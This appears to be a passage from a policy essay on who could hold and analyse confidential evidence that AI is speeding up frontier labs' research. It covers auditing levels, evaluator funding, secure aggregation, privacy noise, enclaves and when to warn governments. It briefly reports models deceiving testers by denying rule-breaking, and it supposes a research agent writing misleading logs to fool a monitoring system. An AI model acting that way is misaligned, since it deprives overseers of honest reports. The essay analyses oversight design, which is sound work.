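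Each approach suits some of the evidence about acceleration. An evaluator can check a claim like "AI leads 26% of our research" against a sample of tasks, then approve or reject it. But "Our research is not accelerating dangerously" depends on a forecast about which informed people disagree, and an evaluator who simply endorsed it would be vouching for a guess. For claims like this, Cotra is right that readers need to see as much of the reasoning as possible.

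### Levels of assurance

A verdict is also hard to use if readers don't know how deeply the evaluator looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies, and say that nobody can yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

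If a company claimed that its research had sped up 1.5 times, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat the calculation from test scores the company supplied. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the claim with computing records and interviews. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out hidden projects or falsified logs. METR's study of Anthropic was probably close to AAL-2 on the narrow question of research speed, so its estimate still depends on Anthropic having reported its data honestly.

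The proposal fits acceleration evidence well in some respects. Auditors could see how a company allocates its computing power, and a few of them could read the most sensitive records on site under stricter secrecy terms. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, which makes sense because an estimate of a company's speed-up can be out of date within weeks. Full reports could go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary.

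But Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. A company could pass an audit of all four without anyone asking how fast its research was going. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits became standard, though people who work there would also know better than most what auditors need.

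### What pilots tell NASA

Evaluators depend on companies for access, but the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA funds, gets its information from individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file reports without an airline's permission.

Suppose a confusing chart leads a pilot to climb above her assigned altitude, and she reports the mistake to NASA. Experienced analysts read her account and may phone her with questions. If they find an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA without naming her. NASA returns the part of the form with her name on it, stamped with the date, and keeps no record of who she is. It also removes details such as the airline and the exact date, then adds the account to a database anyone can search.

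The stamped strip matters because the FAA, though barred from using her report, may learn about the climb from radar. It can then record a violation, but it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension if she meets four conditions:

- her mistake was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years
- she can prove that she filed within ten days

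An AI researcher might similarly report that staff approve their agents' work without reading it. The evaluator would phone the researcher, remove the name and team from the report, and warn the other companies to look for the same habit. Such reports would reveal problems that no company had chosen to measure. The evaluator would have to remove more detail than NASA does, because a description of one unusual project could identify both the company and the person.

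An evaluator couldn't offer the immunity, though. The FAA issues licences, so it can promise not to suspend them. A researcher at an AI company mainly risks being fired or sued by their employer. METR has no power over either, and only legislators could provide the protection.

Voluntary reports are also useless for measuring speed. If NASA receives twice as many reports of altitude mistakes this year, pilots may be making more mistakes or just reporting more of them. A reporting system for AI staff would work well for incidents and for tricks with definitions, but to estimate acceleration, somebody would still need access to the company's records.

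### Who should pay

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in AI.

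Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, roughly 20 times the budget of the American government's testing centre. No other source has offered nearly as much, which is a serious reason to accept the money in the meantime. But an evaluator that hires hundreds of people with one client's money will find it hard to criticise that client.

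METR, which is funded by donations, was discussing using its own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Its research would still become more expensive if companies stopped giving it model access and credits. Donors can have interests too, such as shares in an AI company or a strong view about how dangerous AI is.

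| Who pays | Example | Who can stop the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under examination | Anthropic and Faculty | The company | Harsh findings may cost the evaluator its contract |
| Donors | METR | A few donors | Uncertain income, and donors' own interests |
| A levy on all frontier developers | Fees that fund America's audit regulator | Legislators | Needs a law, and companies will lobby over the rate |
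| General taxation | CAISSI | Congress and the administration | Small budgets and political pressure |

A levy looks like the best way to fund a permanent custodian because no company could reduce its bill by choosing a more lenient evaluator. It needn't be large. If four companies each had a turnover of $20 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $40 million a year. IFP's plan for the American centre implies a cost of $457,000 per person, so the levy would pay for 87 evaluators, enough for a team of 20 at each company.

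If AI companies could choose which evaluator received their levy, evaluators could end up competing for the money, as federal bank supervisors did for fees. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to another federal supervisor, which then received its fees. Charging companies for the hours an evaluator spent would also be a mistake, because it would give them a reason to complain about every additional question. A levy on revenue avoids both problems if an independent board assigns the evaluators.

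Such a board could resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and fees on those companies and on brokers pay for most of its work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would also require evaluators to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving to or from an AI company. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so copying the American system exactly would keep the original conflict of interest.

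### Letting rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic may also test each other's commercial models for safety problems. Mint, citing The Information, reports that they are negotiating a legally binding agreement to do so. Each would use the other's models through an API, the connection that ordinary software customers use, and neither would keep data from the tests.

Rivals have advantages as testers. They understand frontier models at least as well as any nonprofit does, can pay for their own work and have no reason to be gentle. A similar exercise in 2025 found problems for both Anthropic and OpenAI to fix. Anthropic's models were reportedly more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

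But rival companies would be bad custodians of acceleration evidence. The reported agreement covers only models already on sale, so it would miss the unreleased ones that show the latest acceleration. Extending the tests to computing records would give each company the information it most wants about the other. Deleting the data afterwards wouldn't help much, because the testers would remember what they had learned, such as that a rival had just moved half of its experiments to a new method. Mint also notes that the arrangement could attract antitrust scrutiny, and two leading companies that knew each other's research plans would find it easier to coordinate against smaller ones.

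A narrower exchange could still be useful. Without seeing Anthropic's internal records, OpenAI could run an agreed set of AI research tasks on a Claude model already on sale and publish the score beside Anthropic's.

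## Can aggregation or cryptography replace a trusted custodian?

An evaluator, regulator or intelligence agency that held the evidence would see every company's figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates, so that readers see only a total or an average. Cryptographic methods can compute the total without anyone seeing the individual figures. If this worked well enough, companies wouldn't have to trust a custodian with their secrets. The main obstacle is that few companies build frontier AI.

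### Three companies and one total

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, use 26,000, 40,000 and 12,000 chips to run AI agents that do research, and a government agency publishes only the total, 78,000. Alder can subtract its own 26,000 and learn that its two rivals use 52,000 between them.

Alder can't tell exactly how the 52 is split between Birch and Cedar, but it may have other information that narrows the range. If it estimates from public sources that Cedar uses between 10 and 14, it can infer that Birch uses between 38 and 42. If Cedar tells Alder its own figure, Alder can calculate Birch's exactly.

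Publishing the total regularly reveals more than publishing it once. If a fourth company joins the next quarter and the total rises from 78 to 98, everyone can guess that the newcomer uses about 20.

Chan and colleagues note that compute efficiency is less sensitive when reported as an industry aggregate. That is true for the public, who learn almost nothing about any one company from the number 78. Rivals learn more because each already knows one of the figures that went into it.

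### When statisticians withhold a total

Statistical offices have dealt for decades with the risk that a published total will reveal one contributor's figure. Their simplest protection is to require a minimum number of contributors, often three, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Alder, Birch and Cedar would just meet a minimum of three.

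Offices also apply dominance rules, which stop them from publishing a total that comes mostly from one or two companies. One version asks how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest. Alder knows that Birch can't use more than 52, which is 30% above Birch's true figure of 40. The office sets a margin, $p$, and withholds the total if the estimate falls within it:

$$
\frac{\text{total} - \text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest}} = \frac{78 - 40 - 26}{40} = 30\%
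$$

The office would publish the total of 78 if $p$ were 10%, but not if it were 40%. If Cedar used only 2, the total would be 68, and Alder could work out that Birch's figure was at most 42, which is within 5% of the true figure. Offices often keep $p$ secret because a rival who knew it could narrow its guess.

Keeping one number secret usually requires withholding others. If the office published 78 for the industry and 66 for the companies based in one country, anyone could work out that Cedar, the only company based elsewhere, used 12.

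When a total fails these rules, statisticians usually merge it with a broader category. An office could add a dozen small AI developers to the count, but Birch would still account for about half of the total, and the figure would be less informative about the frontier.

### The antitrust safety zone

American antitrust authorities used to have a similar test for rivals that shared data. Hunton's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors* sets out the conditions under which they generally wouldn't challenge an exchange:

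- a third party, such as a trade association, managed it
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five participants contributed to each statistic, and none made up more than 25% of it
- nobody could work out another participant's data from the result

The authorities wrote this "safety zone" for health care in the 1990s. According to WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied it generally in 2014, and the Justice Department cited it in guidance for human resources staff.

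Four frontier developers would be too few. Adding a fifth wouldn't help if one company remained much larger than the rest, as Birch does in the invented example, with 51% of the total. The three-month delay is also a serious drawback when research may be speeding up.

The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements containing this test in February 2023, calling them "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarises a speech that Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official, gave the day before the withdrawal. She argued that having five participants doesn't guarantee safety if together they have a large share of the market, and that AI makes data older than three months more valuable to competitors. The National Law Review reports that she also warned that algorithms can extract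 rivals' strategies from "aggregated" data. Frontier developers would be unusually good at this kind of extraction. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawing Health Care Antitrust Guidance* (2023) records that the FTC withdrew the statements that July by a 3–0 vote.

The two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects.

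An antitrust case in the meat industry illustrates their concern. In late 2023 the Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, a company that collected prices, output and costs from large meat processors, sometimes weekly. The government alleged that Agri Stats "loosely anonymized" the data and sent it back to the processors in reports, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The settlement the Justice Department proposed in May 2026 would restrict how recent the shared data can be and require a monitor. It would also let a subsidiary keep selling less detailed price reports that are open to all interested parties. This suggests that an AI aggregate would be safer if the public got it at the same time as the companies.

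Antitrust law is mainly a problem for an exchange the companies run themselves. A company that answers a compulsory government survey isn't making a deal with its rivals. But a published average could still affect how hard they compete. If Alder sees that the industry has barely accelerated, it may feel able to slow down. Many people worried about AI safety would welcome that, but an agreement between Alder and Birch to slow down together would raise antitrust questions.

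### Adding numbers nobody has seen

Alder, Birch and Cedar can compute their total without giving any custodian their figures. They would use secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. The simplest kind is additive secret sharing.

The companies first agree to count on a clock with 100 positions, so that 99 is followed by 0 and 126 becomes 26. The number of positions must be larger than any possible total, and real systems use an enormous number.

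Each company then splits its figure into three shares. Alder picks 38 and 17 at random, then chooses 71 as the remaining share because 71 + 38 + 17 = 126, which is 26 on the clock. It keeps the 71, sends 38 to Birch and sends 17 to Cedar. Birch and Cedar do the same with their figures:

| | Held by Alder | Held by Birch | Held by Cedar | Sum | On the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's figure | 71 | 38 | 17 | 126 | 26 |
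| Birch's figure | 55 | 93 | 92 | 240 | 40 |
| Cedar's figure | 64 | 29 | 19 | 112 | 12 |
| Subtotal | 190 | 160 | 128 | 478 | 78 |
| Subtotal on the clock | 90 | 60 | 28 | 178 | 78 |

Finally, each company adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals are 90, 60 and 28, which add up to 178, or 78 on the clock.

Alder can't work out Birch's real figure from the 55 it received, because Birch chose that number at random, regardless of its real figure. The announced subtotals don't help either, because each mixes shares from all three companies. Alder learns only the total, 78, but cryptography can't stop it from subtracting its own 26 and finding that its rivals use 52 between them. The method protects the companies against a custodian leaking their figures, but they can still infer as much about each other as they could from an ordinary published total.

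In this version, any company can also block the result by refusing to announce its subtotal. A company that expected an embarrassing total might do this and falsely claim a technical problem.

### Wages in Boston

In the best-known practical example, Boston's city government wanted in 2013 to measure the gap between men's and women's wages from employers' own records. Employers pledged to help but then worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over their payrolls. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisations approached to hold the data were also afraid of being sued. Nobody wanted to be the custodian, and the project stalled until researchers at Boston University offered to measure the gap without one.

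*Secure multi-party computation for analytics deployed as a lightweight web application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the university's system, which collected data in 2015 and again in 2016. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains how it works. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, sends the disguised totals to the university and sends the random numbers to an independent third party. That party adds up all the random numbers and sends the university the sum. The university can then subtract the sum to get the true grand total, but it can't recover any one employer's figures.

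Employers needed only a web browser and a spreadsheet, and they could submit at any time during a session of about two weeks. Even so, the project took two years to launch, partly because the university had to persuade employers that the method was safe.

The Boston wage-data system has stayed in use. Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code* describes an early report that used payroll data for 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) gives a figure of 88 cents for 2025, based on 125,000 records from 101 organisations. Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a similar system for a new state law requiring employers with 100 or more staff to report wage data.

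So the technology works, and it can get data from companies that wouldn't trust a custodian. But four AI companies wouldn't have the protection that 101 contributors provide, where an employer that subtracts its own payroll from the total learns almost nothing about any other.

The system also needs some trust. Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that the university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, could in theory work together to uncover an employer's data. Their reputations and the risk of legal liability make this unlikely. An AI version might give the disguised figures to the American institute and the random numbers to the British one, but a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to break into both.

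A more serious limitation for evidence of acceleration is that nobody can follow up a surprising result, because the university has to write the code for each question before a session begins. The 2025 data showed that men's average performance pay had fallen by 40% since 2023, but Neha Gondal, who analysed the data, said it didn't allow the researchers to explain why men's wages had declined. If a secure calculation showed that AI research had doubled in speed, officials would immediately want to know why, and someone would have to look at the records.

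### A proposal for banks

Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) proposed a similar method for banks in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*. They wrote that before the financial crisis, even AIG and Lehman Brothers didn't have to report their borrowing or other critical risk data to any regulator. Financial companies relied on secrecy because they had found it hard to patent their methods, so forcing them to publish would have helped their rivals.

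In Abbe and colleagues' protocol, each bank sends a random number to every other bank. It then takes its secret figure, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts the ones it sent and announces the result. Every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel when the results are summed. Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this with real-estate loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. Those figures were already public, so the demonstration shows that the arithmetic works but not that banks would trust it with secret data.

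They also suggested computing an index of concentration, which would show whether one bank held most of the risk. An AI version could show whether one company was pulling ahead. The calculation needs two secure sums, one of the figures and one of their squares, and with three companies this would be a mistake. For Alder, Birch and Cedar the squares add up to 2,420:

$$
26^2 + 40^2 + 12^2 = 676 + 1{,}600 + 144 = 2{,}420
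$$

Alder subtracts its own contribution from both sums. The remaining two figures must add up to 52 and their squares to 1,744, so they are 40 and 12. Alder now knows both of its rivals' figures, even though each secure sum worked as designed. The sums don't show which figure belongs to which rival, but Alder could probably guess that from their size.

The companies could instead compute the answer to a single question, such as whether any of them uses more than 50,000 chips for research agents. Cryptographers can in principle compute the answer to any such question, though Abbe and colleagues warn that complicated ones may need too much computing to be practical. A "no" would reveal very little, but if the answer were "yes", every company below the limit would learn that a rival had crossed it. Officials still wouldn't know which company to visit.

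The guarantee in the 2011 proposal holds only if the banks follow the protocol and don't collude. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes newer methods that stay secure even when groups of participants try to extract others' data or corrupt the calculation. But no protocol can detect whether a bank entered the wrong number to begin with.

### Adding noise

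Differential privacy addresses the subtraction problem by adding random noise to the published result. The amount of noise depends on a number called epsilon ($\varepsilon$), which limits how much any one contributor's data can change the probability of a given result. At $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one company's figure can make any result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but needs more noise.

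The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that one contributor could cause. With five companies and figures between 0 and 100, one company that goes from 0 to 100 moves the average by 20. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, which gives

$$
\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{20}{\varepsilon} \approx 28 \text{ points at } \varepsilon = 1
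$$

If the true average share of research led by AI were 30%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the published figure was below 10% or above 50%, and it would sometimes be negative. Readers couldn't tell from such a figure whether the industry had barely automated its research or had automated half of it.

Raising epsilon to 10 would cut the standard deviation to about 3 points, but one company's figure could then change the odds by a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Publishing every quarter also weakens protection, because readers can average out the noise. To keep a total epsilon of 1 over four quarters, the agency would have to add about four times as much noise to each figure.

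The method is much more accurate with many contributors. With 1,000 companies, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 0.14 points. It therefore suits data about people inside a company. If 2,000 researchers rated how much AI speeds up their work on a scale from 0 to 100, the noise would be less than a tenth of a point. Staff could answer without fear that a reader would identify them from the published average, which would remove one of the obstacles to surveys and time-tracking. But the method wouldn't protect their company's secrets.

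### Secure enclaves

Secure multiparty computation works well for sums but is slow for complicated work such as reading a million agent logs. A secure enclave can handle more of that work. It is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which is called attestation.

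In rough outline, Alder, Birch and Cedar would agree on a program and inspect its code. Each would check the chip's signed statement to confirm that the enclave is running only that program, then send its records in encrypted form. The enclave would decrypt them, run the analysis and release only the agreed result. The program could compare how the three companies label their research tasks, which a secure sum can't do.

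Researchers have tried this for AI testing. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which ran benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. It was meant to let developers and auditors who don't trust each other run tests without the developer handing over the model or the auditor handing over the test questions. But judging how a company does its research is much harder than running an agreed test on a model. For that, the enclave would probably need an AI system to read the logs, and the companies would have to agree on one that none of them had built to be lenient. A misbehaving research agent could also write log entries to mislead that system.

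An enclave requires the companies to trust the chip maker instead of the custodian, and chips have flaws. In October 2025 academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker with such a key can fake the signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the companies would have to trust whoever looked after the server. That still takes less trust than letting someone read all their records.

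### Commitments and later audits

With a cryptographic commitment, Birch would combine each quarter's figure with a long random number and publish a digital fingerprint of the two. Nobody could work out the figure from the fingerprint, and Birch couldn't change the figure later without being caught. Without the random number, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

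Birch could also commit to a million log entries with a single fingerprint, by combining the entries' fingerprints in pairs until only one was left. An auditor would then choose entries at random. For each one, Birch would show the entry and about 20 other fingerprints, enough to prove that the entry had been there from the start. Birch could still leave out embarrassing logs before committing, but it could no longer delete an entry after learning that the auditor wanted it.

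Commitments combine well with a secure sum. Birch could commit to 40 before the calculation, then use another cryptographic technique, a zero-knowledge proof, to show that it entered the same number in the sum without revealing it. If an auditor later found that the right figure was 60, Birch couldn't claim to have reported 60 all along. This is probably the most useful thing cryptography can do here. But an auditor still has to see the committed figure and compare it with Birch's records, which takes most of the access and expertise a custodian would need.

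### What goes into the calculation

Abbe and colleagues thought their method would encourage honesty, because a bank whose figure stays secret has little to gain from lying about it. But a company would still have a reason to understate its figure if the total could lead to new rules, as with returns to a statistical office. Nobody could see that Birch had entered 20 instead of 40 in a secure sum, whereas the British Bankers' Association could see each bank's LIBOR submission.

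Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need random examinations and severe penalties for misleading reports. This concedes a lot, because the method is meant to work without a trusted third party and the examiners would be one.

Honest companies can also enter figures that aren't comparable. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could categorize the same computing differently, and that combining their figures without a standard method could be misleading. For example, Alder might count only the chips that run its agents, while Birch also counts the chips its agents use for experiments. By Birch's definition, Alder's figure might be 45 instead of 26, and the total would be 97 instead of 78. Boston's employers had a common measure because they all reported pay in dollars. Spending on AI research comes closer to having one because tax law already defines R&D, so the capital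 share would be easier to combine than most of the other metrics.

Even with true figures and a common definition, the total can stay flat while one company pulls ahead. If Birch increased its research agents from 40 to 60 while Alder cut back from 26 to 12 and Cedar from 12 to 6, the total would still be 78, but Birch's share of the industry's automated research would have grown from about half to more than three-quarters. The concentration index would reveal the change by rising from 0.40 to 0.62, but Alder could also use it to work out Birch's new figure. With so few companies, rivals will learn a good deal about a company from any public statistic detailed enough to show that it is pulling ahead. A custodian who had seen the three figures could tell officials about Birch in private.

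## When should a custodian warn governments or the public?

A custodian that tells officials about one company's figures breaks the promise of confidentiality that persuaded the company to share them. If it warns officials too readily, companies will stop trusting it and officials will stop listening, but if it waits for proof, the warning may come too late to help. Before the first worrying figure arrives, the custodian therefore needs to decide how sure it must be to give a warning.

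### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the custodian thinks there is a probability $p$ that a company's research is accelerating dangerously. If it warns and there is no danger, society pays the cost of a false alarm, $C_F$. If it stays silent and the danger is real, society pays the cost of a missed warning, $C_M$. Warning is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

$$
(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}
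$$

If missing a real danger does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the custodian should warn when it puts the probability of danger at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, or higher. It would therefore sometimes warn about dangers it thought probably didn't exist. Of the warnings it gave at exactly 10%, nine out of ten would be false.

Nobody knows the two costs precisely, but a recent Anthropic decision gives some idea of $C_F$. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a false alarm caused every American company to pause for six weeks, the pause would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

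False alarms can also do direct harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness.

The cost of a miss, $C_M$, should include only the harm that a warning could have prevented. If nobody who hears the warning can act on it, $C_M$ is close to zero, however bad the danger is. American officials currently have few ways to stop a company's internal research. Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Such a law would make warnings much more valuable.

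The custodian should be surer of its evidence before it warns the public than before it warns an official. A mistaken public announcement could move markets and alarm other governments, while a mistaken private call to an official would do little harm. A public warning also prevents less harm once the government already knows.

### What one signal is worth

Suppose the custodian starts with a 5% probability that a company's research is accelerating dangerously. It then sees a sudden jump in the company's compute efficiency. Jumps like this appear in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

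$$
\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.040}{0.135} \approx 30\%
$$

In 1,000 such cases, 50 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would produce the signal. Of the 950 harmless cases, 95 would also produce it, so about 30% of the 135 cases with the signal would be dangerous. The custodian should warn anyone whose threshold for a warning is 10%, even though the warning will probably be a false alarm.

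A second independent signal of the same quality would raise the probability to about 77%. A second team that reads the same logs doesn't provide one, because any error in the logs would mislead both teams. A confidential staff survey or invoices from a chip supplier would be closer to independent.

The decision to warn depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 7.5% after the same jump and wouldn't warn. The workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could therefore agree on what had happened but disagree about whether to tell anyone. The custodian should write down its starting probability before it opens the data, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to justify a decision.

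### Looking every month

A custodian that checks often will eventually see something alarming by chance. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$
1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%
$$

Real checks overlap because each month's data include the previous months', so the true figure would be lower. In 1969, statisticians studying this problem in medical trials found that checking accumulating data ten times raised a 5% error rate to about 19%.

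Large medical trials deal with this through a data monitoring board, a small group of independent experts who see the confidential results while the trial is running, when the doctors and usually the sponsor can't. Before the trial starts, the board and the sponsor agree on stopping boundaries, which set how strong the evidence must be at each review to justify ending the trial early. One common design, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is very strict at first and relaxes later. With four reviews, a chance result would cross the first boundary about once in 10,000 trials, while the last boundary is close to the usual 5% standard. In 2002 the board of a large American trial of hormone therapy recommended stopping it about three years early because breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary.

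A custodian that wanted a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year of independent monthly checks would have to cut the chance at each check to about 0.43%. That would also make it miss more real dangers, so it should choose the yearly rate by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed dangers instead of just copying the 5% used in medicine.

The O'Brien–Fleming design, which is strictest at early looks, would be a poor fit because acceleration could be most dangerous early on, before anyone has collected much data. Stuart Pocock's design, which is equally strict at every look, seems more suitable. Medical boards also treat their boundaries as guides to their judgement. A custodian should have the same freedom, but if the evidence crosses a boundary and the custodian decides not to warn, it should have to record why.

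### How other institutions release secrets

The World Health Organization (WHO) has detailed rules for releasing a government's secrets. Under Article 10 of the International Health Regulations of 2005, WHO asks a government to verify outside reports of a possible international health emergency, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the government declines, WHO may tell other governments what it knows when the size of the risk justifies it.

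Article 11 covers information that came from the government. WHO generally can't share this with other countries until it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, or found evidence that the country can't contain it. It must consult the government first but doesn't need its permission. It may then also inform the public if other information about the outbreak is already circulating and people need a reliable account.

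Governments don't always meet these deadlines. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China to verify reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and China replied on 3 January. WHO alerted other governments two days later. The regulations contain no penalty for a late answer.

Nuclear warnings are much slower because governments vote on them. An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the head of the IAEA, who passes it to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state hasn't complied, it reports this to all members and to the UN Security Council. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site in August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance more than three years later, in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

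On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel must have planned an attack of that size long before the vote, but the timing let Iran claim that the agency had helped to justify it.

American banking law leaves regulators less choice. Under prompt corrective action, a system Congress created in 1991, a bank that becomes undercapitalised normally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators must usually put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. These triggers can come late, because capital tends to fall only after a bank's other problems are well advanced. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed.

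Intelligence Community Directive 191 (2015) requires US intelligence agencies to warn a person or group when they have credible and specific information that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. If officials are unsure whether the information meets that standard, they should lean towards warning. They can leave out details that would expose a source, or waive the duty if any warning would unduly endanger sources or operations, but they must document the waiver. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a public gathering in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall.

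| System | Trigger | Who decides | Main weakness | Worth copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Refusal of help, international spread or a declared emergency | WHO | No penalty for late replies | Power to go ahead after a refusal |
| Nuclear | A finding of non-compliance | 35 governments | Votes can take years | A fixed route to the Security Council |
| Banking | Capital below a set level | Mostly the law itself | Capital is a late signal | Deadlines that force action |
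| Intelligence | A credible and specific threat to life | The agency that has the information | Waivers to protect sources | Written reasons for staying silent |

### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier developers have already written down what they would consider dangerous acceleration, although their definitions are far apart.

| Company | Acceleration threshold | Automation threshold |
|---|---|---|
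| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, observed or expected, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research agent better than human scientists |
| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

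A company whose research had sped up 2.1 times could have crossed Anthropic's threshold but still be far from OpenAI's. Whether it had crossed Google's would depend on what "substantially" means.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress in one year. If more computing and better algorithms together used to make training nine times more effective each year, a doubling would make it 81 times more effective in a year. The baseline is the fastest extended period of progress that Anthropic saw without significant help from AI. A fixed baseline matters because a company that sped up by half every year would be 2.25 times as fast after two years, but would never report a doubling if it compared itself only with the year before.

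Anthropic says it clarified this definition in April 2026 because readers could have taken the February version to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach.

OpenAI's threshold comes much later. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold was met. This is plausible, since seven months of progress at five times the 2024 pace would equal 35 months at that pace. The critique also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself and hasn't defined a "generational" improvement or said how many months "several" is. It proposes stopping when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. Outsiders could test this more easily, but it measures a model's abilities rather than the speed of research. OpenAI's alternative threshold, a superhuman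 research agent, might be met earlier, so three years is a worst case.

The thresholds could also change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has since proposed industry-wide capability limits based mainly on perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company that improved its models mainly through such reasoning could accelerate a great deal without approaching a perplexity limit.

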